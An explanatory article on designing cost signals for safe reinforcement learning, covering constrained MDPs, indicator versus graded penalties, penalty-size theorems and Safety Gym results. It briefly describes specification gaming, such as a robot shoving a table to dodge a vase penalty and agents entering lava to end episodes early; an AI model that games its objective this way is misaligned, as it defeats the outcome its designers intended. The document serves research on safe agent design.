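# Designing cost signals for safe reinforcement learning: graded penalties and what agents learn from them

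## What a cost signal is and how penalties are graded

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the *reward* that scores its progress on the task, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that could do damage during or after training, such as robots that work near people, cars on public roads, and programs that run a power grid. It usually adds a second number, the *cost*, which records how unsafe each step was. A designer may assign the same cost to all accidents or a higher cost to a hard collision than to a light one, and agents trained on the two versions can behave quite differently.

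### The learning loop

Suppose, for example, that a simulated robot must cross a room to reach a door, and the room contains a vase and a person walking about. At each time step, the robot receives a *state*, which describes the situation, here its own position and speed and the locations of the vase and the person. It picks an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up. The simulator then works out the next state and returns a reward, say 10 for reaching the door and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one run, from the starting position until the robot reaches the door or a time limit.

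The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions, so in a given state the robot may have a 90% chance of turning left and a 10% chance of turning right. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return. An average is needed because the person walks differently in each episode and the policy may itself involve chance.

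Designers often *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points for the door count for about 6.1 at the start if the robot needs 50 steps and about 3.7 if it needs 100, so the robot earns more by arriving sooner. Discounting the cost the same way would make a collision at step 100 count little more than a third as much as a collision now, so some designers leave the cost undiscounted. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of simulated piano-playing tasks, discounts the reward and adds up the cost at full value.

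### Reward, cost and limit

Nothing so far discourages the robot from knocking over the vase. If the quickest route to the door runs through the vase, training will favour that route. The simplest remedy is a *penalty*, a negative amount included in the reward, such as −5 points whenever the robot breaks the vase. The alternative is a *cost function*, which scores how unsafe each step is, separately from the reward.

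Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for keeping cost separate from reward, partly because a cost can be reused across tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building. They also observe that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, past which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit on cost can mark that point, whereas a plain penalty keeps rewarding every further reduction at the same rate.

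The *cost limit*, written *d*, is the expected total cost per episode that the designer allows. Reward, cost and limit together make up a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha and colleagues call the prevalent formalism in the field and trace to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before.) In its simplest form the problem is

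$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

where π is the policy, *r<sub>t</sub>* and *c<sub>t</sub>* are the reward and the cost at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Suppose a broken vase costs 1 and *d* is 0.05. The robot may then break the vase in one episode out of twenty, and among the policies that stay within this limit, training looks for the one with the highest return. A designer who wants separate limits for vases and for people writes two cost functions and gives each its own *d*. The limits must be attainable, of course. If the person sometimes walks into the robot whatever the robot does, a limit of zero collisions leaves no policy to choose.

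The limit applies to an average, so a designer who chooses it accepts that some episodes will exceed it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Some require every episode, or even every step, to stay within the limit with probability 1. These stricter constraints usually make the agent safer but lower its return. The right choice depends on how bad a single violation would be.

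### The designer's four choices

Designing a cost signal means deciding what counts as a violation, how large the cost of each violation is, when the agent receives it, and whether it goes into the reward or into a constraint. A designer can easily make one of these four decisions without noticing.

A simulator cannot compute "breaking the vase" until somebody turns it into a test, which might be based on contact, movement, a fall or a distance. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes such tests from a verbal description. For a robot that pushes a box among hazards and pillars, the final version returned 1 when the robot came within about 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.60 metres of a pillar, and 0 otherwise. An earlier draft had flagged 40% of the safe samples as unsafe. The feedback was that this was too conservative and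 that the rate should be 10% to 30%, so the boundary of "unsafe" came from a tolerance for false alarms and had little to do with the physics of a collision. Gaps in a test can lead to *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that fulfils an objective as written but misses the outcome its author intended. For example, a robot that is penalised for touching the vase but not for shoving the table under it may learn to shove the table.

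Next comes the amount. An *indicator cost* is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, whatever its severity, so that nudging the vase and smashing it cost the same. A *graded cost* grows with the danger or the harm. If the cost of a collision equals the robot's speed in metres per second, a bump at 0.2 costs 0.2 and a crash at 2 costs 2, ten times as much. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, however, and a designer who takes energy as the measure of harm would put the crash at a hundred times the bump. So the decision to grade a cost still leaves open how steeply it should rise. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a collection of planning problems such as stock management, uses a straight line: the cost is proportional to the distance by which a quantity overshoots or undershoots its bounds, multiplied by a factor for each category. Where there are several kinds of violation, the designer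 can add them up with weights,

$$c_t=\sum_k \alpha_k\, c_{k,t}$$

where *c<sub>k,t</sub>* is the cost of kind *k* at step *t* and α<sub>*k*</sub> is its weight. *OmniPiano* combines its costs for contact between the hands, motor power and excessive joint motion in this way.

Indicator costs are crude, but they make the limit *d* easy to interpret. The average number of violations per episode is always at least the probability of one or more violations, as Wachi and colleagues show, so a limit of 0.05 on an undiscounted indicator cost also caps the chance of any violation in an episode at 5%. *d* no longer has this simple interpretation when costs are weighted.

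Counting cost per step rather than per entry can change which of two paths has the higher total. In a maze task from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a marked cell and has a budget of 5. Two crossings of two steps each cost 4, which is within the budget, and one crossing of six steps costs 6, which exceeds it. If the agent incurred a cost of 1 per entry instead, the two short crossings would cost 2 and the long one 1. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that a limit on total cost does not distinguish one long violation from several brief ones. They propose a separate measure, the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

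A *dense cost* gives a signal before a violation occurs, for example by rising as the robot nears the vase. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when the cost varies continuously with proximity, almost every episode incurs some cost, so the learning algorithm can estimate the average cost from far fewer episodes than if it had to wait for rare breakages. A proximity cost is often a form of *shaping*, which means adding reward or cost terms that guide learning but do not measure the outcome that matters. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the same technique for rewards, where a robot rewarded only at its goal learns nothing until it happens to arrive, and a small reward along the way gives it an earlier signal to learn from.

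A designer can subtract the cost from the reward or limit it with a constraint. In the first case, the agent maximises *r* − λ*c*, where λ is a weight that the designer fixes before training. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, explained the difficulty of choosing this weight with the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose a trip pays 10, the fine is 20, and fast driving brings one extra trip a day and one extra collision every four days. Driving fast then earns an extra 10 a day and adds an average of 5 in fines, so training will favour it, as it would at any fine below 40. Under a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine while the car exceeds that rate.

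Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer cannot work out the right penalty weight λ from a desired level of safety before running the training. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything. They propose constraints instead, and they address the criticism that a constraint still needs a cost function, in which a mistake is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they can learn rewards. This seems fair, but the criticism still applies to any cost function written by hand. A constraint spares the designer from choosing λ, but it does not help the designer decide what counts as a violation or how bad one violation is compared with another.

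### Two routes across the room

The robot's choice can depend on how bad one violation is compared with another. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the door. Route A passes close to the vase, with a 10% chance of breaking it. Route B passes close to the person, with a 1% chance of hitting them. The robot learns these risks by crossing the room many times in simulation, and since the routes are otherwise equal, it settles on the one with the lower expected cost.

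| Cost of breaking the vase | Cost of hitting the person | Expected cost of route A | Expected cost of route B | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | either |
| 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |

With an indicator cost, the robot takes route B, past the person. The training has worked correctly, because hitting the person costs the same as breaking the vase and accidents on route B are ten times rarer. With a 10% chance of breaking the vase and a 1% chance of hitting the person, the robot switches routes only if hitting the person costs more than ten times as much as breaking the vase. The ratio needed depends on the risks. If the chance of hitting the person were one in a thousand, the ratio would have to exceed 100, and a designer who set it to 50 would still get a robot that takes route B.

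Multiplying both costs by the same factor doesn't change which route the robot prefers on cost alone. The factor matters only when the robot weighs cost against reward or when the total cost is compared with a limit. The ratio between the costs expresses the trade-off between the harms. A designer who sets them at 1 and 50 treats striking one person as being as bad as breaking fifty vases. Using an indicator cost makes the two harms count equally, probably without the designer intending it. The theory doesn't determine the right ratio. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, among the field's unsolved challenges and leaves open how to set such weights.

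A constraint handles the two routes differently from a penalty. Keep the costs at 1 and 50, but let route B be shorter, so that it earns a return of 10 against 9 for route A, and set the limit on expected cost at 0.30. Route A's expected cost of 0.10 is well within the limit, but route B's 0.50 exceeds it. The best policy under the constraint takes each route half the time, for an expected cost of exactly 0.30 and a return of 9.5. No fixed penalty makes this the only best policy. The robot does best by always taking route B if λ is below 2.5, and route A if λ is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, both routes score 8.75, so all mixtures of them tie, including those that break the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise, and that folding the costs into the reward, even with the ideal weights,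 does not reliably recover it.

The same post concedes that randomisation is hard to defend in engineering, where somebody may have to explain why the machine did what it did. In this room, the explanation would be that route A leaves some of the robot's allowance unused, so the robot sometimes takes the quicker route B past the person, whom it hits in one crossing out of 200. A designer who finds this unacceptable can remove the person from the weighted sum and write a separate cost function for hitting them, with its own limit. If that limit is 0.001 expected strikes per episode, the robot may take route B at most one time in ten.

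## How large a penalty must be: three results on unsafe states

The simplest way to rule out violations is to give the agent one fixed penalty for entering any unsafe state. If the penalty is too small, the agent can get a higher return by entering unsafe states than by avoiding them. This mistake recurs in published reward functions for self-driving cars. Three groups of researchers have worked out how large the penalty must be, each under different assumptions about the world. Their results concern the *optimal* policy, the one with the highest return. Training may not reach that policy, so the penalty that is best in theory can work poorly in training.

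### The car that can no longer stop

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, begin with a car approaching a pedestrian. At some distance the car can still stop. Closer in, at the same speed, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call this second state *irrecoverable*, meaning that it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it ends in one. The designer has to list only the violations, not the irrecoverable states, which would take detailed knowledge of the car's physics to identify.

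Their result assumes a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The reward per step lies between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and the discount factor γ is below 1. There must also be a number *H\** such that, from any irrecoverable state, a violation follows within *H\** steps whatever the agent does. For the car, *H\** is at most the number of steps it needs to brake to a standstill.

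An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives −*C* at every step. To find a sufficient *C*, Thomas and colleagues compare the best that an unsafe action could bring with the worst that a safe action could bring. At best, the unsafe action earns *r*<sub>max</sub> for *H\** steps and then −*C* for ever, which adds up to

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*})-C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

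A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations for ever, so even at worst it can collect *r*<sub>min</sub> at every step, a total of *r*<sub>min</sub>/(1 − γ). Requiring the unsafe total to be smaller than the safe one, and solving for *C*, gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, *C* must exceed about 1.87 if *H\** is 10 and about 7.23 if *H\** is 20. The threshold rises because discounting shrinks a penalty 10 steps away to 35% of its full size and one 20 steps away to 12%, while the agent keeps collecting reward until the penalty arrives.

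Suppose the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and chooses an action every 0.2 seconds. It needs 2 seconds, or 10 steps, to stop from 10 metres per second, and 20 steps to stop from 20 metres per second. A car that may reach the higher speed needs almost four times the penalty because its crash can become unavoidable earlier, which leaves more steps between the decision that causes the crash and the penalty. The greater damage from a faster collision plays no part, since the formula has no term for harm.

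The derivation is off by one step because it counts *H\** from the unsafe action, while the assumption counts it from the irrecoverable state that follows. A designer who measures *H\** from the irrecoverable state should use *H\** + 1 in the exponent, which raises the two thresholds to about 2.19 and 8.14.

The agent has to learn the dynamics of its world. Thomas and colleagues prove that the penalty still works with a learned model under two conditions. For each action, the model must give a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and some action must look good enough even in the worst of these cases. Their program relaxes these conditions. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, uses them to simulate runs of 10 steps, and recalculates *C* from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It averages over the networks' predictions because planning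 for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

They tested the program on four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. It matched or beat the returns of safe-learning methods that use no model, with far fewer violations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses the same comparison to decide how low the estimated return of unsafe actions must be for agents that learn from recorded data.

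The argument does not carry over easily to environments with randomness. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is safe if the agent can then keep the probability of ever reaching a violation below *p*, and unsafe if it leads to a violation within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. The condition on *C* then has *q*γ<sup>*H*</sup> − *p* in its denominator. They note that *q* cannot exceed *p*, so the denominator is negative and no positive penalty meets the condition. The comparison fails because, in the worst case, the safe action incurs the penalty at once with probability close to *p*, while in the best case, the unsafe action incurs it later and with no greater probability. Raising *C* therefore lowers the worst case for the safe action faster than the best case for the unsafe one. This method does not find a sufficient penalty, although one may still exist.

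### Why a larger penalty leaves the optimum alone

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask whether a penalty large enough to prevent failure might also distort the task. They apply the penalty once, at the moment of failure. Their central concept is the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. They assume deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, permanent failures and a start inside the kernel. Outside the kernel, failure must follow within *T<sub>f</sub>* steps, a condition similar to the *H\** assumption.

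Under these conditions they prove that a finite threshold *P\** exists. Above it, every optimal policy avoids failure and also earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn. Raising the penalty further changes neither fact. A policy that never fails never pays the penalty, so its return is the same whether the penalty is 100 or 100 million, and only the policies that do fail lose by the increase. For an agent that acts in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

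$$P^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

where *R<sub>U</sub>* is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, *R*<sub>out</sub> is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, *R*<sub>in</sub> is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it, and *V*<sub>min</sub> is the return of the best safe policy from the least favourable state in the kernel. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and *V*<sub>min</sub> = 0, the threshold is about 22.9 for *T<sub>f</sub>* = 10 and 82.4 for *T<sub>f</sub>* = 20.

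These penalties are more than ten times those of Thomas and colleagues, mainly because the agent receives the penalty only once. When γ is 0.9, a penalty of 1.87 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 18.7 on entry. The rest of the difference comes from slightly different ways of counting steps. A designer who applied a penalty of 1.87 only once would fall far short of what the guarantee requires.

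The threshold also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward of 1 only at its equilibrium, at the right distance with no radial speed, any penalty above zero is enough. When they gave the reward at roughly the right distance regardless of speed, the sufficient penalty rose to 111, because the satellite could now earn reward while flying too fast to avoid failure. With a different reward, which subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the sufficient penalty was 136. Negative rewards of this kind can make early failure attractive, because failing stops them from accumulating.

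In another of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a deliberately bad reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of *e* per unit of time, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and 39 if it takes 3. Applying the penalty when the robot crosses the edge would reduce these figures to about 1.6 and 1.9. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier event whenever one unrecoverable event leads to another.

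### The Minmax penalty

A robot whose wheels sometimes slip meets neither set of assumptions. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance by changing what counts as safe. A policy is safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible from every starting point, even if the smallest possible value is well above zero. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>. Expressed as a reward, their formula for it is

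$$\min\left\{r_{\min},\ (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

*D* is the *diameter*, the longest average time an episode can take, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. It matters because an agent that loses reward at every step may enter an unsafe state to end a long episode.

*K* is the *controllability*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and *K* is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If two policies differ by only 20 percentage points in their chance of a safe ending, switching to the safer one lowers the average penalty by only a fifth of the full amount. The penalty must therefore be five times as large to outweigh the same gain in task reward.

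Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate both quantities with a four-state world. From the start, one action leads to a halfway state with probability 1 − *p* and to the unsafe state with probability *p*, and the other action reverses these probabilities. At the halfway state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − *p* at each step and otherwise stays there. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the unsafe state incurs the penalty instead. Reaching the goal through the halfway state takes 1 + 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, and the penalty must exceed that number.

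| Slip probability *p* | Controllability *K* | Diameter *D* | Penalty from the formula | Penalty needed with these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | above 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 | above 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | above 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 12.5 | above 11 |

At *p* = 0.4 the formula gives a penalty almost four times as large as this task requires. The 2023 paper nevertheless presented the formula as the exact threshold below which any penalty produces unsafe policies. The revised *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) uses diameter and controllability only to bound the Minmax penalty from above and below. It also shows that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

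The learning algorithm in the 2023 paper sets the penalty without calculating *D* and *K*. During training, it records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, where a state's value is the return the agent can expect from there on. The penalty is the difference between the two. If the estimates have ranged from −2 to 8, an agent that enters an unsafe state receives −10. This range can only widen, so the penalty never shrinks, and accidents tend to increase it by lowering the estimates. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the same rule and stress that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

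The 2023 experiments began with a small grid in which the agent starts next to lava. It earns 1 at the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaces the one it chose. The results are averages over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones produced agents that ended the episode early by entering the lava, and large ones made training take longer. The learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. When the researchers made random actions more frequent, the penalty grew and the agent took longer routes. The failure rate still rose, because no policy can fully protect an agent that starts beside lava and sometimes moves at random.

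The researchers also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among hazards, in a version of a *Safety Gym* task where any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared the learned penalty with a standard algorithm and two constraint-based ones whose cost limit was zero, over 10 runs each. The other three algorithms took short, risky routes and failed fairly often. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also reduced return somewhat. When collisions no longer ended the episode, as in the original task, the agent with the learned penalty still had fewer violations but struggled to earn reward. The method therefore seems to need unsafe states to be final, as the theory requires.

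### Why larger penalties still slow learning

The proof that larger penalties do no harm applies to an agent that has already found the best policy and never incurs the penalty. It is consistent with the slower training on the lava grid, because an agent in training incurs penalties while trying actions to learn where they lead.

Suppose the agent takes a random action one step in ten, and at the edge of the lava one direction in four is fatal. It then enters the lava on 2.5% of the steps it spends at the edge. The average penalty for each of those steps is 0.125 if entering the lava carries a penalty of 5, and 25 if it carries a penalty of 1,000. Many algorithms evaluate the agent's policy with its random actions included. Under the larger penalty, an agent trained with such an algorithm will learn to avoid safe squares near the lava, even if the only way to the goal leads past them.

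Neural networks make the problem worse. A network that estimates returns has to represent a drop of 1,000 points between neighbouring states, and a 1% error in that drop is 10 points, which may be more than the whole task is worth. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold for networks, because changing the estimates for doomed states also changes those for safe ones. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with a network, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

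Experiments are consistent with this advice. When Thomas and colleagues fixed *C* by hand, larger values led to fewer violations and slower gains in reward. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a study of programs that override an agent's unsafe actions, includes four agents trained without such a program, at penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The agent with a penalty of 0.1 earned the highest return. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000 as points of comparison. Its penalised training of a simulated quadrotor started from a policy that could already follow the quadrotor's path, so the agent did not have to learn to fly under the penalty.

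### When grading changes the policy

None of these papers trains an agent on penalties of different severity, but their proofs imply that grading sometimes has no effect on the optimal policy. If the agent can avoid all hazards with certainty, and the penalty for each one exceeds its threshold, the optimal policy incurs no penalties. It is therefore the same whether the designer sets penalties of 100 for a vase and 10,000 for a person, or 10,000 for both.

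Grading can do harm if the scale starts too low, so the penalty for even the lightest violation must exceed the threshold. With the threshold of 22.9 from the earlier example and a penalty of 100 times the speed at impact, a collision at 2 metres per second receives a penalty of 200, well above the threshold. A bump at 0.2 metres per second receives only 20, and the proof no longer rules out an optimal policy that bumps into things gently whenever this saves time.

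The relative sizes of the penalties matter once some risk is unavoidable, as on the two routes past the vase and the person. The Minmax approach minimises the total probability of an unsafe ending, so an agent trained with it would choose a 1% chance of hitting a person over a 2% chance of breaking a vase. Nangue Tasse and colleagues recognise that hitting a baby is worse than breaking a vase, and suggest multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each kind of harm. But a weight below 1 gives up the guarantee for that harm. Giving the least serious harm a weight of 1 and the others larger weights would avoid this.

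When some risk is unavoidable, a penalty can also be too large. If every trip carries some chance of a collision and the penalty is a million points, cutting that chance from 1.00% to 0.99% is worth 100 points. An agent that earns 10 points per trip would stop driving if doing so reduced the risk by even that much. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance when no policy can rule out failure, and they suggest a limit on risk for such cases.

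Grading also matters when a limit permits some violations, because the costs determine what the agent can do within the limit. With an indicator cost, a limit of 0.05 per episode treats scuffs and deaths alike. If a scuff costs 1 and a death costs 50, the same limit allows a scuff in 5% of episodes or a death in 0.1%. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object that any such limit still permits rare catastrophes. They treat a requirement of no failures as the extreme case, where the limit is zero or the cost is infinite. Grading has no role there, because any failure breaks the limit.

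Grading also matters during learning, even where all hazards are avoidable. Suppose two early episodes end in a collision, one at 2 metres per second and one at 0.2. Under a fixed penalty they score the same, so the agent gets no signal that driving slowly was better. A graded penalty gives the slower episode the higher return, which encourages the agent to slow down before it has learned to avoid collisions. A penalty of 25 plus 100 times the speed would keep this signal and still exceed the threshold of 22.9, even for the gentlest collision.

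## Safety Gym: one cost for every kind of violation

Thomas, Massiani and Nangue Tasse looked for penalties large enough to rule out avoidable violations. Many experiments instead allow some unsafe behaviour in each episode. Their most commonly used tasks come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, and its successors. By default, every unsafe step in Safety Gym has a cost of 1, whether the robot grazes the edge of a marked area or rams a moving object.

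### Three robots and five things to avoid

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simplest of its three robots, Point, moves on a flat floor with one motor for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors and must coordinate the motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each.

Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal, it moves to a marked circle, which then jumps to a new place. In Button, it presses the lit one of several buttons, and in Push, it pushes a box into a circle. The robot earns a reward for finishing the task and a shaping reward for getting closer. Each combination of robot and task has three levels, with no dangers, some dangers or many, which makes 18 environments with a cost and 9 without. The simulator draws a new layout for every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

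The dangers are of five kinds:

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Being inside it | 1 |
| Vase | A light, movable block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it | 1 for contact, plus 1 per metre per second of the vase's speed |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it | 1 |
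| Button | Any button other than the lit one | Pressing it | 1 |
| Gremlin | An object that travels in a circle | Touching it | 1 |

The robot incurs no cost for hitting some of these objects, such as one vase in Level 1 of Goal and one pillar in Level 1 of Push.

### How the costs become a single number

At each step, the simulator reports one cost for each kind of element and an aggregate cost. The aggregate is either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator, which is 1 if any of them is above zero. Suppose the robot shoves a vase to a speed of 2 metres per second and touches a pillar in the same step. With the default weights, the sum is 4: 1 for touching the vase, 2 for the vase's speed and 1 for touching the pillar. If the robot only brushes the vase, moving it at 0.1 metres per second, the sum is 1.1. The indicator is 1 in both cases.

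The indicator is the default, and Ray and colleagues used it in all their experiments, with a cost of 1 for any unsafe interaction "regardless of source". The cost therefore doesn't depend on how hard the agent hit something, what it hit, or how many things it hit at once. The indicator discards the weights, so raising the weight of a gremlin to 50 would not change the cost. Ray and colleagues also put all kinds of danger under a single limit, but the simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of element, so a designer can give gremlins a limit of their own.

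With an indicator cost, severity matters only if it changes how long a violation lasts. A vase adds 1 for every step in which it moves, so a hard knock that sends it sliding may incur a higher cost than a light one. But a robot that hits a pillar at speed and bounces off may touch it for a single step, at a cost of 1, while a robot that leans gently against it for ten steps incurs a cost of 10.

### What a limit of 25 permits

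Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25, so the robot could do something unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average. It could meet this limit by spending 25 steps inside hazards in every episode, spending 100 steps inside them in one episode out of four, or pushing against a gremlin for the whole of one episode in 40. Unlike a limit of 0.05, a limit of 25 does not cap the probability that an episode contains a violation.

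The limit also doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. Suppose one policy cuts across the edges of hazards for 30 steps per episode, and another drives into gremlins for 20 steps. If a hazard stands for a wet floor and a gremlin for a person, most designers would prefer the first policy, but only the second is within the limit. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that exceeds it, so they would rank the second policy higher despite its worse harm.

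An indicator cost makes the limit of 25 easy to interpret as a count of unsafe steps, and researchers at Ubisoft chose indicator costs for game characters for a similar reason. Lowering the limit to zero is not a simple fix, because agents trained on an indicator cost often fail to reach zero violations. A later method, AutoCost, addresses this problem.

### The case for a constraint

With a constraint, the designer does not have to guess a penalty weight before training. As OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Safety Gym, "we pick outcomes", and the algorithm finds the trade-off that achieves them.

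Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty may eventually produce a safe policy but doesn't constrain how the agent behaves during training. This matters far more on a real machine than in a simulator, and they expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate well enough. They also cite engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it out of circumstances that lead to harm, a requirement that already has the form of a constraint.

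### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train an agent under a constraint is to keep the penalty but let the algorithm adjust its weight. The method solves

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big)$$

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, *J<sub>r</sub>* is the average return, *J<sub>c</sub>* is the average total cost per episode and *d* is the cost limit. The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats three steps:

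1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the average return and cost.
2. Adjust θ to increase the return minus λ times the cost. The term λ*d* is the same for every policy, so it has no influence here.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(*J<sub>c</sub>* − *d*), or by 0 if that is negative. The step size η is a small number that the designer chooses.

The third step raises the penalty while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent is below.

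Suppose the agent has only two policies. The bold policy earns a reward of 10 per episode at a cost of 50, and the careful one earns 4 at a cost of 0. If the average cost can be at most 25, the agent does best by using the bold policy as often as the limit allows, which is half the time. If it picks between the two policies with a fair coin toss before each episode, its average reward is 7 and its average cost is 25.

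As with the two routes past the vase and the person, no fixed penalty weight makes this mixture the single best policy. The bold policy scores 10 − 50λ and the careful one scores 4, so the agent prefers the bold policy below λ = 0.12 and the careful one above it. At exactly 0.12, it is indifferent between them and all their mixtures.

Now suppose the algorithm adjusts λ, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.001. The bold policy exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises by 0.025 per round and reaches 0.125 after five rounds. The careful policy now scores higher. Its cost is 25 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.1 and the bold policy scores higher again. From then on the two policies alternate, averaging a reward of 7 and a cost of 25. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets a cost of either 50 or 0. A neural network usually changes more gradually, so its cost tends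 to drift above and below the limit.

### The results of 2019

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of carrying one over. They divided each return by PPO's return, and each violation by how far PPO exceeded the limit.

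Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.24 and a violation of 0.026. TRPO-Lagrangian did slightly better on both, with 0.331 and 0.018. CPO had a return of 0.784 and a violation of 0.593. If the cost limit were 25 and PPO's average cost were 125, these violations would mean a cost of about 28 for PPO-Lagrangian and 84 for CPO. So CPO kept most of the reward largely by exceeding the limit. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Achiam was the lead author of that paper and also an author of the new comparison. He and his colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors.

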